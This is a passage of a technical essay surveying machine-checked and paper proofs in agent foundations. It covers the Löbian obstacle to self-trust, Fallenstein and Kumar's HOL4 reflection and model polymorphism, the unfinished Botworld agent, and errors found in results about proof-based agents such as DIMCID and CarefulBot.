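Another commenter on Payor's post suggested settling for near-certainty, with each generation accepting a successor whose chance of failure was provably below a small limit. The limits would shrink fast enough to keep the whole chain reliable. With limits of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the total risk over infinitely many generations would be at most 1%. Payor replied that anything achievable with probabilities could probably be achieved in logic too, once researchers had found some missing pieces.

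*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that reason probabilistically. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, though he gave no positive tiling result. The agents in the paper maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs, and follow versions of updateless decision theory. The paper sketches conditions under which they tile.

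*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes one of these results as a theorem that a certain updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs are coherent and that it knows all their logical consequences. The document claims to replace the assumption of logical omniscience with a condition on how the agent learns, and to relax another assumption so that it only has to hold on average in the long run. That would be a considerable improvement, since no real agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Neither work's abstract mentions a machine-checked proof, and even a full formal proof of these results would not verify the arguments about proof-based agents.

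### Where a formal version might be

In Lean, the main developers of Foundation list their areas as logic, arithmetic, set theory, incompleteness and provability, and don't mention agents or successors. The two libraries on bounded agents are about games between programs, according to their descriptions. The Isabelle and Rocq proofs described earlier stop at Löb's theorem, and the Agda paper goes only as far as FairBot. HOL4 has the relative of parametric polymorphism.

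Berns's *Formalized Agent Foundations* is the most likely place to find a machine-checked tiling argument, because its title could cover tiling as well as cooperation. The "paper proof" ratings below are provisional because they rest on the published descriptions of these libraries. A search of Berns's source files, or of smaller repositories, could overturn them.

| Argument | Level of checking | What a formal proof would still need |
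|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle, logical core | Full formal proof | Nothing |
| Löbian obstacle, claim about agents | Paper proof | Definitions of action, goal and successor |
| Finite chain of weaker theories | Paper proof | The same definitions, and the rule for trusting "never" sentences |
| Fallenstein's infinite sequence | Paper proof | A coding of ZFC proofs, and theories that refer to one another |
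| Procrastination paradox | Paper proof | A sequence of theories and the agents' rule |
| Parametric polymorphism, 2013 version | Paper proof | PA with κ, and the soundness argument for each value of κ |
| Payor's result | Paper proof | Programs as bots, and a formula for good\* |
| Tiling for expected-utility agents | Paper proof, partly in sketch form | Probabilities, utilities and a decision theory |

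## Which proposals for Vingean reflection were built in a proof assistant?

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built one proposal for Vingean reflection, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4, which has checked the logical principle behind it. They also started on a toy agent that would use the principle, but apparently never finished it.

### The problem and the suggester–verifier design

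Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason more abstractly. According to the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser doesn't capture this abstract reasoning. Formal proof does, since one can prove that a program has some property without running it. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base everything they do on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

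*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) defines an agent with two components. The *suggester*, a clever program that is not fully trusted, receives an observation and proposes an action, along with a proof in some theory T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. The *verifier*, a simple program, checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. As long as the theorems of T are true, a bad suggester can make the agent miss better actions but can't make it do worse than the default.

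Now suppose that the suggester proposes replacing the whole agent with a new one of the same design. It has to prove two things:

- The new agent's default is at least as good as the old agent's.
- The new agent always does at least as well as its own default.

Proving the second runs into the Löbian obstacle. The new agent departs from its default only when it has a proof that doing so is no worse, but to conclude that it is in fact no worse, T would have to trust its own proofs. If T did prove that its theorems about the new agent's actions are true, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that *every* action is at least as good as the new default, so the default would provably be the worst possible policy.

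The Löbian obstacle also helps by blocking the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify leaving the button to its later self, so it takes the default action, which here is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Higher-order logic inside higher-order logic

HOL4 implements higher-order logic, or HOL, which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Every term has a type, such as "number" or "truth value", and a theorem can contain a type variable that stands for any type. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, work with two copies of this logic. "Outer HOL" is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems, and "inner HOL" is a copy that they define as data inside outer HOL.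 Write □φ for "inner HOL proves the formula φ". They aim to prove □φ → φ in outer HOL, in five steps.

A short program converts any term of outer HOL into a tree that represents the same term in inner HOL. For example, it converts "the successor of x" into a tree that applies the constant named "Suc" to the variable named "x".

**2. A universe of sets.** Inner HOL needs something to be about. In the standard semantics, each of its types stands for a non-empty set, and each term stands for a member of the set for its type. Outer HOL therefore needs a type µ whose elements behave like sets. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain one by assuming that µ is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, which means that it is

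- uncountable,
- a strong limit: if a set is smaller than µ, so is the set of all its subsets,
- regular: if one combines fewer than µ sets, each smaller than µ, the result is still smaller than µ.

An inaccessible µ has as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself. One can so pair each element with one of those subsets, and count x as a member of y if x lies in the subset paired with y. The three properties then supply the set theory axioms that HOL needs. Uncountability provides an infinite set, the strong-limit property provides power sets, and regularity provides unions.

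Kumar and three other colleagues had already proved in HOL4 that, given a universe of sets like µ, inner HOL is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true in all of its models.

**4. A model with the right meanings.** Truth in a model is useful only if each constant means the same thing in the model as it does outside. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a separate model for each φ. They copy every type of outer HOL that φ mentions into µ, giving different objects different copies, and interpret inner "Suc" as the copy of the real successor function. They treat every other defined constant and type the same way. Their tool then works through φ from its smallest parts upward and proves that φ is true in the model exactly when it is true outside the model.

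5. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model by step 3, and therefore true outside it by step 4.

The tool is about 1,800 lines of ML, a programming language, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. HOL4's kernel checks each theorem the tool produces, so nobody needs to trust the tool itself.

The tool has to run separately for each φ, but a second version of the principle covers infinitely many cases with one theorem. If φ(v) is a statement about a number v, the tool can prove that for every v, if inner HOL proves φ for the numeral of v, then φ(v) is true. An agent needs this version to reason about successors it hasn't yet seen, since a number can encode a successor's program.

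### Why Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this

The tool can prove □φ(n) → φ(n) even when φ(n) is false. For example, let φ(v) be "v is not the successor of any number", which is false for 3. The tool still proves □φ(3) → φ(3). If HOL proved this outright, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove φ(3), and HOL would be inconsistent.

But what HOL4 accepts has a hypothesis. Write I for "µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic type of individuals". The theorem is

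I → (□φ → φ),

where □ refers to proofs in HOL that do *not* assume I. For φ(3), it amounts to saying that if there is a large enough inaccessible cardinal, HOL doesn't prove that 3 has no predecessor. Löb's theorem would apply if the same theory appeared on both sides, but HOL with I vouches only for HOL without it. The relationship resembles that between PA+1 and PA.

Putting the assumption inside φ does not get around this. If φ is "if µ is inaccessible, then ψ", the inner proof can assume an inaccessible cardinal. But φ then mentions µ, and the model has to fit a copy of every type in φ inside µ, so the tool adds the hypothesis that µ is smaller than itself, which makes the theorem useless. Using a different type variable, ν, inside φ avoids the contradiction, but the outer theorem then assumes two inaccessible cardinals, one larger than the other. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,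 the outer assumption always has to be stronger than the inner one.

### Model polymorphism

That gap doesn't matter for a system that replaces itself once. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but can install any new version of itself that comes with a safety proof. If every version must keep the same installer, a simple code comparison can enforce this, and the engineers need to establish only once that the proofs it accepts can be trusted. If new versions may also change the installer, each generation has to trust the proofs that the next one will accept. Each application of the reflection principle would then use up another inaccessible cardinal, and later generations would run out.

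Model polymorphism, which they take from *Vingean Reflection*, avoids this by letting the number of cardinals vary. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that µ is at the top of a chain of t nested inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. LCA(0) requires only that µ be at least as large as the type of individuals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and every later version to which it leads, behaves safely through t updates. The HOL4 theorem is:

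If inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose that the initial system, v₀, installs a version v only with an inner proof of "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)". Its safety then follows by counting updates:

1. The engineers verify v₀ itself up to its first update, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. Assume LCA(t + 1), and suppose that v₀ installs v. By the HOL4 theorem, Safe(t, v) holds.
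3. This is true of every v that v₀ could install. So v₀ is safe through one update more, which gives Safe(t + 1, v₀).
4. From steps 1 and 3, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for all t.

The theorem requires one extra cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update, so the two cancel. Step 4 is exactly what v₀ requires of a new version, so v₀ meets its own requirement. If inner HOL can reproduce the argument, as Fallenstein and Kumar say it can, v₀ may install a copy of itself, and the copy may do the same. Parametric polymorphism works similarly, with an unspecified constant κ that falls by one at each step. Model polymorphism replaces κ with the variable t. It is named for the slightly different model that the proof builds for each value of t.

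To conclude that v₀ is safe for *any* number of updates, one has to assume LCA(t) for every t, which requires an infinite hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal would more than supply them, since it is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has elements. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but if the ordinary axioms of set theory are consistent, no one can prove from them that even one inaccessible cardinal exists.

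A safety claim about a file on a disk thus depends on some very large infinite cardinals. In this argument, the cardinals only measure how much each generation trusts the next, though they seem out of proportion to the claim.

The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says that model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It adds that nobody regards the approach as the final word, although the reasons for dissatisfaction "seem insufficiently articulated".

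### What HOL4 checked

| Claim | Status | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever inner HOL proves is true in its models | HOL4 theorem, from earlier work | A universe of sets |
| An inaccessible µ provides such a universe | HOL4 theorem | None |
| □φ → φ, for a given φ that doesn't mention µ | HOL4 theorem, produced by the tool | I |
| The theorem used in model polymorphism | HOL4 theorem, for any given Safe(t, v) without type variables | LCA(t + 1), in the conclusion |
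| A Mahlo cardinal provides LCA(t) for every t | Stated in prose | |
| The self-replacing operating system is safe | Argued in prose | LCA(t) for every t |
| A working self-modifying system | Left to future work | |

The HOL4 theorems count as full formal proofs of what they state, which includes the assumption that large cardinals exist. If the result is quoted without that assumption, as "HOL4 has proved that provable statements are true", it has only a conditional formal proof. The short Lean example about FairBot assumes Löb's theorem, which further work could prove, but the HOL4 result will always need some assumption stronger than HOL.

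In the theorem for model polymorphism, "Safe" is a placeholder. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest the numerical relation v ≠ t + 1 as a simple example, and HOL4 would also accept the theorem for that relation. The paper does not define an operating system, an update or an installer in HOL4, so the four-step argument above has still not been machine-checked.

Trying to build the system revealed problems that the theory hadn't suggested. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important came from HOL's type variables. A constant such as "the empty list" has instances at infinitely many types, and a model has to interpret all of them consistently. Fallenstein and Kumar's tool handles only the finitely many instances that occur in φ, and labels each with its type so that two types can't be confused. The code is public in the *hol-reflection* repository.

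Fallenstein and Kumar note that the theorem prover Milawa already lets users replace its entire proof checker, provided they first prove that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. This condition doesn't require inferring that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Payor's Bot\* similarly requires a future proof of safety instead of safety itself. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it, so there is already a program that approves its own successors and has a machine-checked guarantee. But each new checker can only find proofs faster or in larger steps, and can't prove anything that the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested building a version of HOL that would accept a new checker given a proof that its theorems are true, which would let the logic itself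 become stronger.

### Botworld

The follow-up project was supposed to replace the placeholder with an actual agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a grant of $36,750 to Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge. The agent would operate in Botworld, a toy world in which robots move on a grid and can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another, so a robot's program is part of the world it reasons about. The task was to build an agent that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design, where "safe" might mean that a certain robot is never destroyed.

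By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had defined Botworld in HOL4 and designed a suggester–verifier agent for it, according to their conference slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. They had only a "partial proof" that the agent was correct, and their library for model polymorphism was unfinished. The code was in the repository machine-intelligence/Botworld.HOL, and a draft report was online.

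A second set of slides from the same year shows how the pieces fit together. Botworld is a function from one state of the world to the next, and each robot runs a program written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. To compare a suggestion with the default, the agent uses a state with a hole in it where its own command belongs. It can fill the hole with either command and reason about what would follow. A command includes the program that the robot will run next as well as its action, so changing its own code is just another move. Kumar and Fallenstein give the agent's procedure in four steps:

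1. Run the default program to get a default command.
2. Run the suggester, which receives the observation and the default command, and returns another command with a theorem.
3. Check that the theorem has the correct form, namely that the suggested command leads to at least as much utility as the default.
4. Output the suggested command if the theorem passes, and the default if not.

Step 2 requires the agent to run a program that it receives as data, which the verified version of CakeML couldn't yet do. Kumar and Fallenstein worked around this by pasting the suggester's code into the agent's, which makes the suggester awkward to replace later.

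The other main difficulty was size. For the suggester to prove anything about Botworld, the inner logic needs its own definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. The 2015 tool handled these definitions one at a time, and its running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein started on a different library that would introduce definitions as axioms wherever possible. That should save time, but someone then has to check that every axiom is true in the model, or the guarantee is lost.

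They concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". Kumar estimated that it would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into CakeML and the other prerequisites. The whole grant amounts to about $9,000 for each of the four remaining person-years.

Two years later, Kumar was working at DeepMind and spoke of the project in the past tense. In an interview with Creighton (2019), published in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, he called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection "a massive undertaking". He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and "got a better sense of what it would take to prove it" and to build a prototype agent. This implies that by 2019 they had neither the theorem nor the agent. Kumar didn't say why they had stopped,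 but the estimate of four person-years probably explains it. Botworld and the agent's design are defined in HOL4, but the claim that the agent is safe had at most a partial formal proof when the work was last described.

The project would be easier to resume now. In 2017 the plan depended on Candle, an unfinished theorem prover for HOL that runs on CakeML. Its developers have since completed it and proved it sound down to machine code. Language models also wrote most of the code in some recent formalisations, such as the Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues, so a 2017 estimate of the effort required may no longer be accurate.

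### Proposals that use probabilities

Three other proposals replace proof with probability, at least in part. Each has a paper proof. The HOL4 and Lean work described so far doesn't cover them, but somebody else may have formalised them, so "paper proof" is a minimum rating.

**Probabilistic reflection.** In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz assigned a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol P for those probabilities. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, they assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

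A version of the liar paradox shows how this avoids contradiction. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, which means the system is wrongly certain that P(G) is less than 1. But it is also certain that P(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99 and every other number below 1, so its error is smaller than any positive amount.

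A fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't provide a program to compute it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs. Formally proving that the assignment exists would therefore not make the system a safe basis for trusting a successor.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed **reflective oracles** in 2015. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself queries the oracle. It answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half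 the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Agents with such an oracle can reason about others as powerful as themselves without an infinite regress. This existence proof also relies on a fixed-point theorem.

**Logical induction**, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. The probabilities are treated as market prices, set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. This gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. Roughly, on the assumption that it will give a sentence a probability above 90% on some later day, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90% today. The approximation becomes exact only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day.

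This last result might be the easiest of the three to formalise, because the algorithm is computable and its daily prices come from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which HOL Light and Isabelle have long included. The formal version would still need definitions of the market and its traders, and long arguments about limits.

Kumar told Creighton that logical induction could also offer a satisfying solution to the problem of self-reference. It doesn't fit the current suggester–verifier design, because the verifier accepts only proofs and logical induction produces probabilities. Kumar and Fallenstein's list of future work includes an improved design that could use such probabilities.

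## Does machine-checking change how far these results should be believed?

Machine-checking should raise confidence in results about bounded agents, which only search for proofs up to a length limit, but it adds little confidence in the 2014 results about FairBot and PrudentBot. Nobody appears to have found a mistake in the short proofs that those two agents cooperate. Several other claims about proof-based agents have turned out to be wrong or unproved, and most of them concern bounded agents.

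### The agent that always defects

DIMCID stands for "Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection". Critch and colleagues designed it to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. Otherwise it cooperates.

Critch and colleagues ask, in an exercise they mark as easy, how DIMCID plays against CooperateBot. They answer in a footnote that both cooperate. This seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

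Duclaux and colleagues show that the answer is wrong. Let p be "DIMCID defects against its opponent" and let q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID".

1. DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so ¬p → q is equivalent to p ∨ q, "p or q".
2. DIMCID defects exactly when it finds such a proof, so p ↔ □_k(p ∨ q).
3. A proof of p yields a proof of p ∨ q, so □_k p → □_k(p ∨ q). Together with step 2, this gives □_k p → p.
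4. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is true for all sufficiently large k.

The argument works for any q, so against any given opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough. It therefore exploits CooperateBot instead of cooperating with it. The refutation also settles a question the 2022 paper left open, which is how DIMCID and Bounded FairBot play against each other. For large k, "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so Bounded FairBot finds no proof of it, and both agents defect.

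DIMCID's own defection makes its search succeed. If it defects, the condition "I cooperate" is false, so the whole "if" statement it is trying to prove is true. CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and its cooperation does not have the same effect. When it cooperates, the condition is true, so the statement is true only if the opponent cooperates too.

Step 3 has a small gap as printed. A proof of p ∨ q is a little longer than the proof of p it is built from, so it doesn't fit if the proof of p already uses all k symbols. The ⌊k/2⌋ limit that Critch and colleagues use for CIMCIC also repairs the refutation. Duclaux and colleagues report that they formalised their results in Lean. Lean would not accept step 3 as printed, so the formal proof must account for the extra length somehow.

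Critch and colleagues could have found the correct answer in 2022. Immediately after the exercise, they use a self-fulfilling argument of the same kind to prove that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot. That argument also works for CooperateBot with almost no changes.

A GL solver would also have pointed to the mistake. Without length limits, DIMCID's equation is p ↔ □(p ∨ q). If p is ⊤, the right-hand side is □⊤, which is true, so ⊤ is a solution, and by the fixed-point theorem it is the only one. DIMCID is therefore equivalent to DefectBot in the 2014 framework. This doesn't prove anything about a particular k, but it would have been a good reason to doubt the footnote.

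### Two CarefulBots crash

The forum post *Modal Chicken* applies modal agents to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst if neither swerves. The goal is an agent that swerves if and only if its opponent doesn't, so the post defines CarefulBot, which swerves exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't. The post's first theorem is that CarefulBot swerves against itself.

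The theorem is false. A reader, apparently the forum user AlexMennen, pointed out in the comments on *modal chicken* that the proof treats "CarefulBot swerves" as if it implied "it is provable that CarefulBot swerves". The reader added that the conclusion can't be right either, because if CarefulBot swerved against itself, there would be a proof that it doesn't, and the proof system would have proved something false.

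In GL, the equation for this match is p ↔ □¬p, where p means "CarefulBot swerves against itself". Its solution is □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent, so both drivers go straight and crash. The world-by-world method gives the same result: CarefulBot swerves at world 0 and goes straight at every later world.

Another commenter suggested a more cautious agent that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Suppose two such agents search for proofs in different theories, PA+n and PA+m, with n larger than m. The commenter correctly concluded that the agent with the stronger theory drives on and the other swerves, but soon began to doubt the proof. The proof relied on PA+n having an axiom that whatever PA+m proves is true, but PA+n adds only consistency statements to PA. For PA+1 against PA, the first agent drives on at every world, and the second swerves from world 1 onwards.

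These mistakes are only weak evidence against the professional literature, because a newcomer to the subject wrote the post and asked readers to point out misunderstandings. But they show how easily a plausible self-referential argument can go wrong, and how quickly a solver can test one.

The post also describes a second agent, AstuteBot, in English, with a more precise version of each clause in brackets. The reader who refuted the theorem complained that the English and bracketed versions mean different things. No solver or proof assistant would detect this error, because both work only with the formal version.

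### Changes between versions of the papers

The versions of the 2014 paper differ on an important mathematical claim, that all its theorems carry over to bounded agents. In January 2014, Barasz and colleagues used this claim to justify moving from runnable programs to formulas of arithmetic, which they openly called a "bait-and-switch". They added that variants of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs were well known among logicians. In 2021, they updated the paper to indicate that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved.

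The update withdraws a claim of proof but doesn't show that any theorem is false. It was accurate for PrudentBot but seems slightly too strong for FairBot, because Critch had by then published a bounded version of the result that FairBot cooperates with itself, under assumptions about the proof system.

Other changes were more about presentation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists a workshop version of the 2014 paper with the authors in a different order. In the abstract of his 2016 preprint, Critch promised "powerful implications" for game theory, while the abstract of the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), simply presents two theorems. Peer review had not caught the gap that led Critch to correct his theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

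The table compares these errors with the whiteboard proof about Newcomb's problem that two researchers got wrong in 2015.

| Error | Could a GL solver catch it? | Could a proof assistant? | Could a careful reader? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whiteboard proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some work | The Haskell solver |
| CarefulBot swerves against itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | A reader |
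| DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot | Yes, in the unbounded version | Yes | Yes | Duclaux and colleagues |
| All the 2014 theorems hold for bounded agents | No | Yes, because the proofs were missing | Yes, for the same reason | Unclear; the paper's 2021 update acknowledged it |
| The hypothesis of Critch's theorem | No | Yes | Probably only a specialist | The language model GPT-5.6 Sol |

A proof assistant would have rejected all five claims, since none had a valid proof, but there is no record of one finding any of the errors. Duclaux and colleagues don't say whether they noticed the DIMCID error on paper or while working in Lean. Someone also has to choose to formalise a claim, and people are unlikely to choose the answer to an easy exercise. The solver could have caught three of the five with a few minutes' work.

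### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checked theorem can differ from the sentence used to describe it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for every opponent there is a threshold for k above which DIMCID defects. They also describe DIMCID as behaviourally equivalent to DefectBot, a stronger claim that is false for any fixed k.

Suppose k is a million. Only finitely many sentences have proofs in S of at most a million symbols. DIMCID has to prove a different sentence for each opponent, because the sentence names the opponent, and there are infinitely many possible opponents. Its search therefore fails against all but finitely many of them, and it cooperates. Some of these opponents always defect but are too long for DIMCID to reason about in a million symbols. DIMCID with a fixed k can therefore be exploited, unlike DefectBot.

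The only difference is the order of "for every opponent" and "for every large k". A proof assistant keeps track of that order in the formal theorem but doesn't affect the summary.

Definitions can go wrong even more simply. In their proof that CIMCIC can't be exploited, Critch and colleagues write the agent's condition as "if the opponent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". The first half should be "if CIMCIC cooperates". An agent built from the printed condition would always find a proof and cooperate even with DefectBot. Their code for a probabilistic version of Bounded FairBot also returns an agent under a name that the function never defines. Readers correct such slips without noticing, but anyone who formalises the paper has to decide what the writers meant.

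An axiom audit would not catch such a slip. If someone copied the faulty condition into Lean, the kernel would accept correct theorems about the faulty agent, and those theorems would depend only on the standard axioms. It therefore helps to record, for each formal theorem, whether a proof assistant has checked the proof and whether a person has compared the statement with the original claim.

DIMCID is a harder case, because its formal condition is the one its designers wrote down. They wanted an agent that defects if its opponent would exploit it. In English, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" suggests that the opponent defects in response to cooperation. The formula requires no such connection and is true whenever DIMCID defects. A formal proof can show what follows from the formula, but people have to judge whether the formula expresses what the designers meant.

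The Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues makes statements easier to compare by giving every match result the same form. Each theorem gives the two programs, their actions, and whether the result holds for every k or only for all sufficiently large k. An automatic check during compilation confirms that each pair of programs in their experiments either has a proved result or is explicitly listed as open. Readers have to learn the form only once, though they still need to examine the programs' definitions separately.

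Language models wrote most of that library, which doesn't affect whether its proofs are valid, because the kernel checks them. But a mathematician who writes a proof by hand may notice that a definition is wrong, because the proof is suspiciously easy or because they get stuck where they shouldn't.

When a model writes thousands of lines at a time, people have to find such problems by reading the definitions and statements. They can also ask for extra theorems as tests. For example, a proof that the faulty CIMCIC cooperates with DefectBot would expose the error. A large table of match results provides many such tests, but only if somebody compares the results with what the agents should do.

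### Where the doubt lies

One view is that checking these proofs is mostly unnecessary. The original proof that FairBot cooperates with itself takes two sentences given Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the result in a short appendix. These derivations repeat the same few steps, so they aren't fully independent, but the solver gets the same answer by a different method. The longer 2014 proof, for two FairBots with different code, labels one line a "tautology" when it depends on the derivability conditions D1 and D2. This mistake is harmless, and many readers have had the chance to find a more serious one.

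On this view, the serious doubts are about the model. Barasz and colleagues give this view good support, although they wrote before machine-checking these results was much of an issue. They call the setup "notably artificial", above all because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They suggest that governments and corporations may resemble their agents more closely than individual people do, but they don't consider even that application straightforward. They claim to have shown that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

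The part of the 2026 preprint about incomplete information shows how much can depend on the model. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive probabilities for who their opponent might be, instead of the opponent's source code. A version of Bounded FairBot cooperates if it assigns enough probability to programs that it can prove would cooperate with it. This agent can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of those programs. The proof that FairBot is unexploitable is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that FairBot can read its opponent's source code.

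They also prove that if players can change what their programs do without changing what their opponents observe, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For instance, if opponents see only a program's behaviour on a set of test inputs, its designer can make it defect on every other input.

Duclaux and colleagues looked for equilibria among eight programs with partial information about their opponents, starting from match outcomes that Lean had checked. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removes. When the information concerned how opponents behave and programs needed a probability of at least 0.5 before cooperating, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at 14% transparency. The required transparency rose to 48% when programs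 needed a probability of 0.8, and to 100% when they needed certainty. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs, but the general pattern is a good reason to question whether the theorems apply to agents that know little about each other.

The opposing view is that people are unusually bad at judging self-referential arguments. When Critch and colleagues asked computer scientists about Bounded FairBot, nearly all predicted the wrong outcome, and Critch and colleagues then got an easy exercise wrong themselves. They concede that the proof of cooperation may be "somewhat intuitively unsatisfying", because its central sentence has no obvious connection to the agents. Duclaux and colleagues say such arguments are laborious and error-prone to work through by hand, and expect them to get harder as the programs and games become more complicated.

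Bounded results also depend on assumptions that can be easy to miss in a short proof. The assumption that a system can verify its own proofs efficiently takes one line to state, but proving a version of it for S took up most of the Lean development. Before then, even a reader who accepted every line of the paper proof had to take it partly on trust that a suitable system existed.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 97% confident that a proof is valid and, if it is, 80% confident that the statement fits the agents the reader cares about. The reader's overall confidence is then 97% × 80% = 77.6%. A formal proof that raises the first number to 99.9% raises the overall confidence only to 79.9%. Raising the second number from 80% to about 82.4% would help just as much.

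Even that small gain depends on the formal statement matching the one on paper. If there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, overall confidence is 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.783. But for a reader who started with only 60% confidence in the proof, the same formal proof would raise overall confidence from 0.48 to about 0.78.

The unbounded results about FairBot and PrudentBot are like the first case. Their proofs are short, a solver confirms the matches, and Löb's theorem already has a full formal proof. The logical core of the Löbian obstacle is similar, because it applies Löb's theorem. It is uncertain, though, whether a real agent would need to justify trust in its successor that way.

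The proof of the bounded Löb theorem was doubtful enough for checking to matter, because the theorem's published hypothesis needed correcting and its assumption about efficient verification had only an informal defence. The Lean proof removes both problems for S, but it doesn't show that Critch's general theorem is correct. Checking is also worthwhile for matches between bounded agents that search for proofs about each other, since the DIMCID error there went uncorrected for about four years.

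For bounded PrudentBot, formalisation should make readers less confident in the 2014 claim that all the theorems carry over. The attempt to prove how PrudentBot plays against FairBot led to an open question about the length of consistency proofs, which the claim gave no reason to expect.
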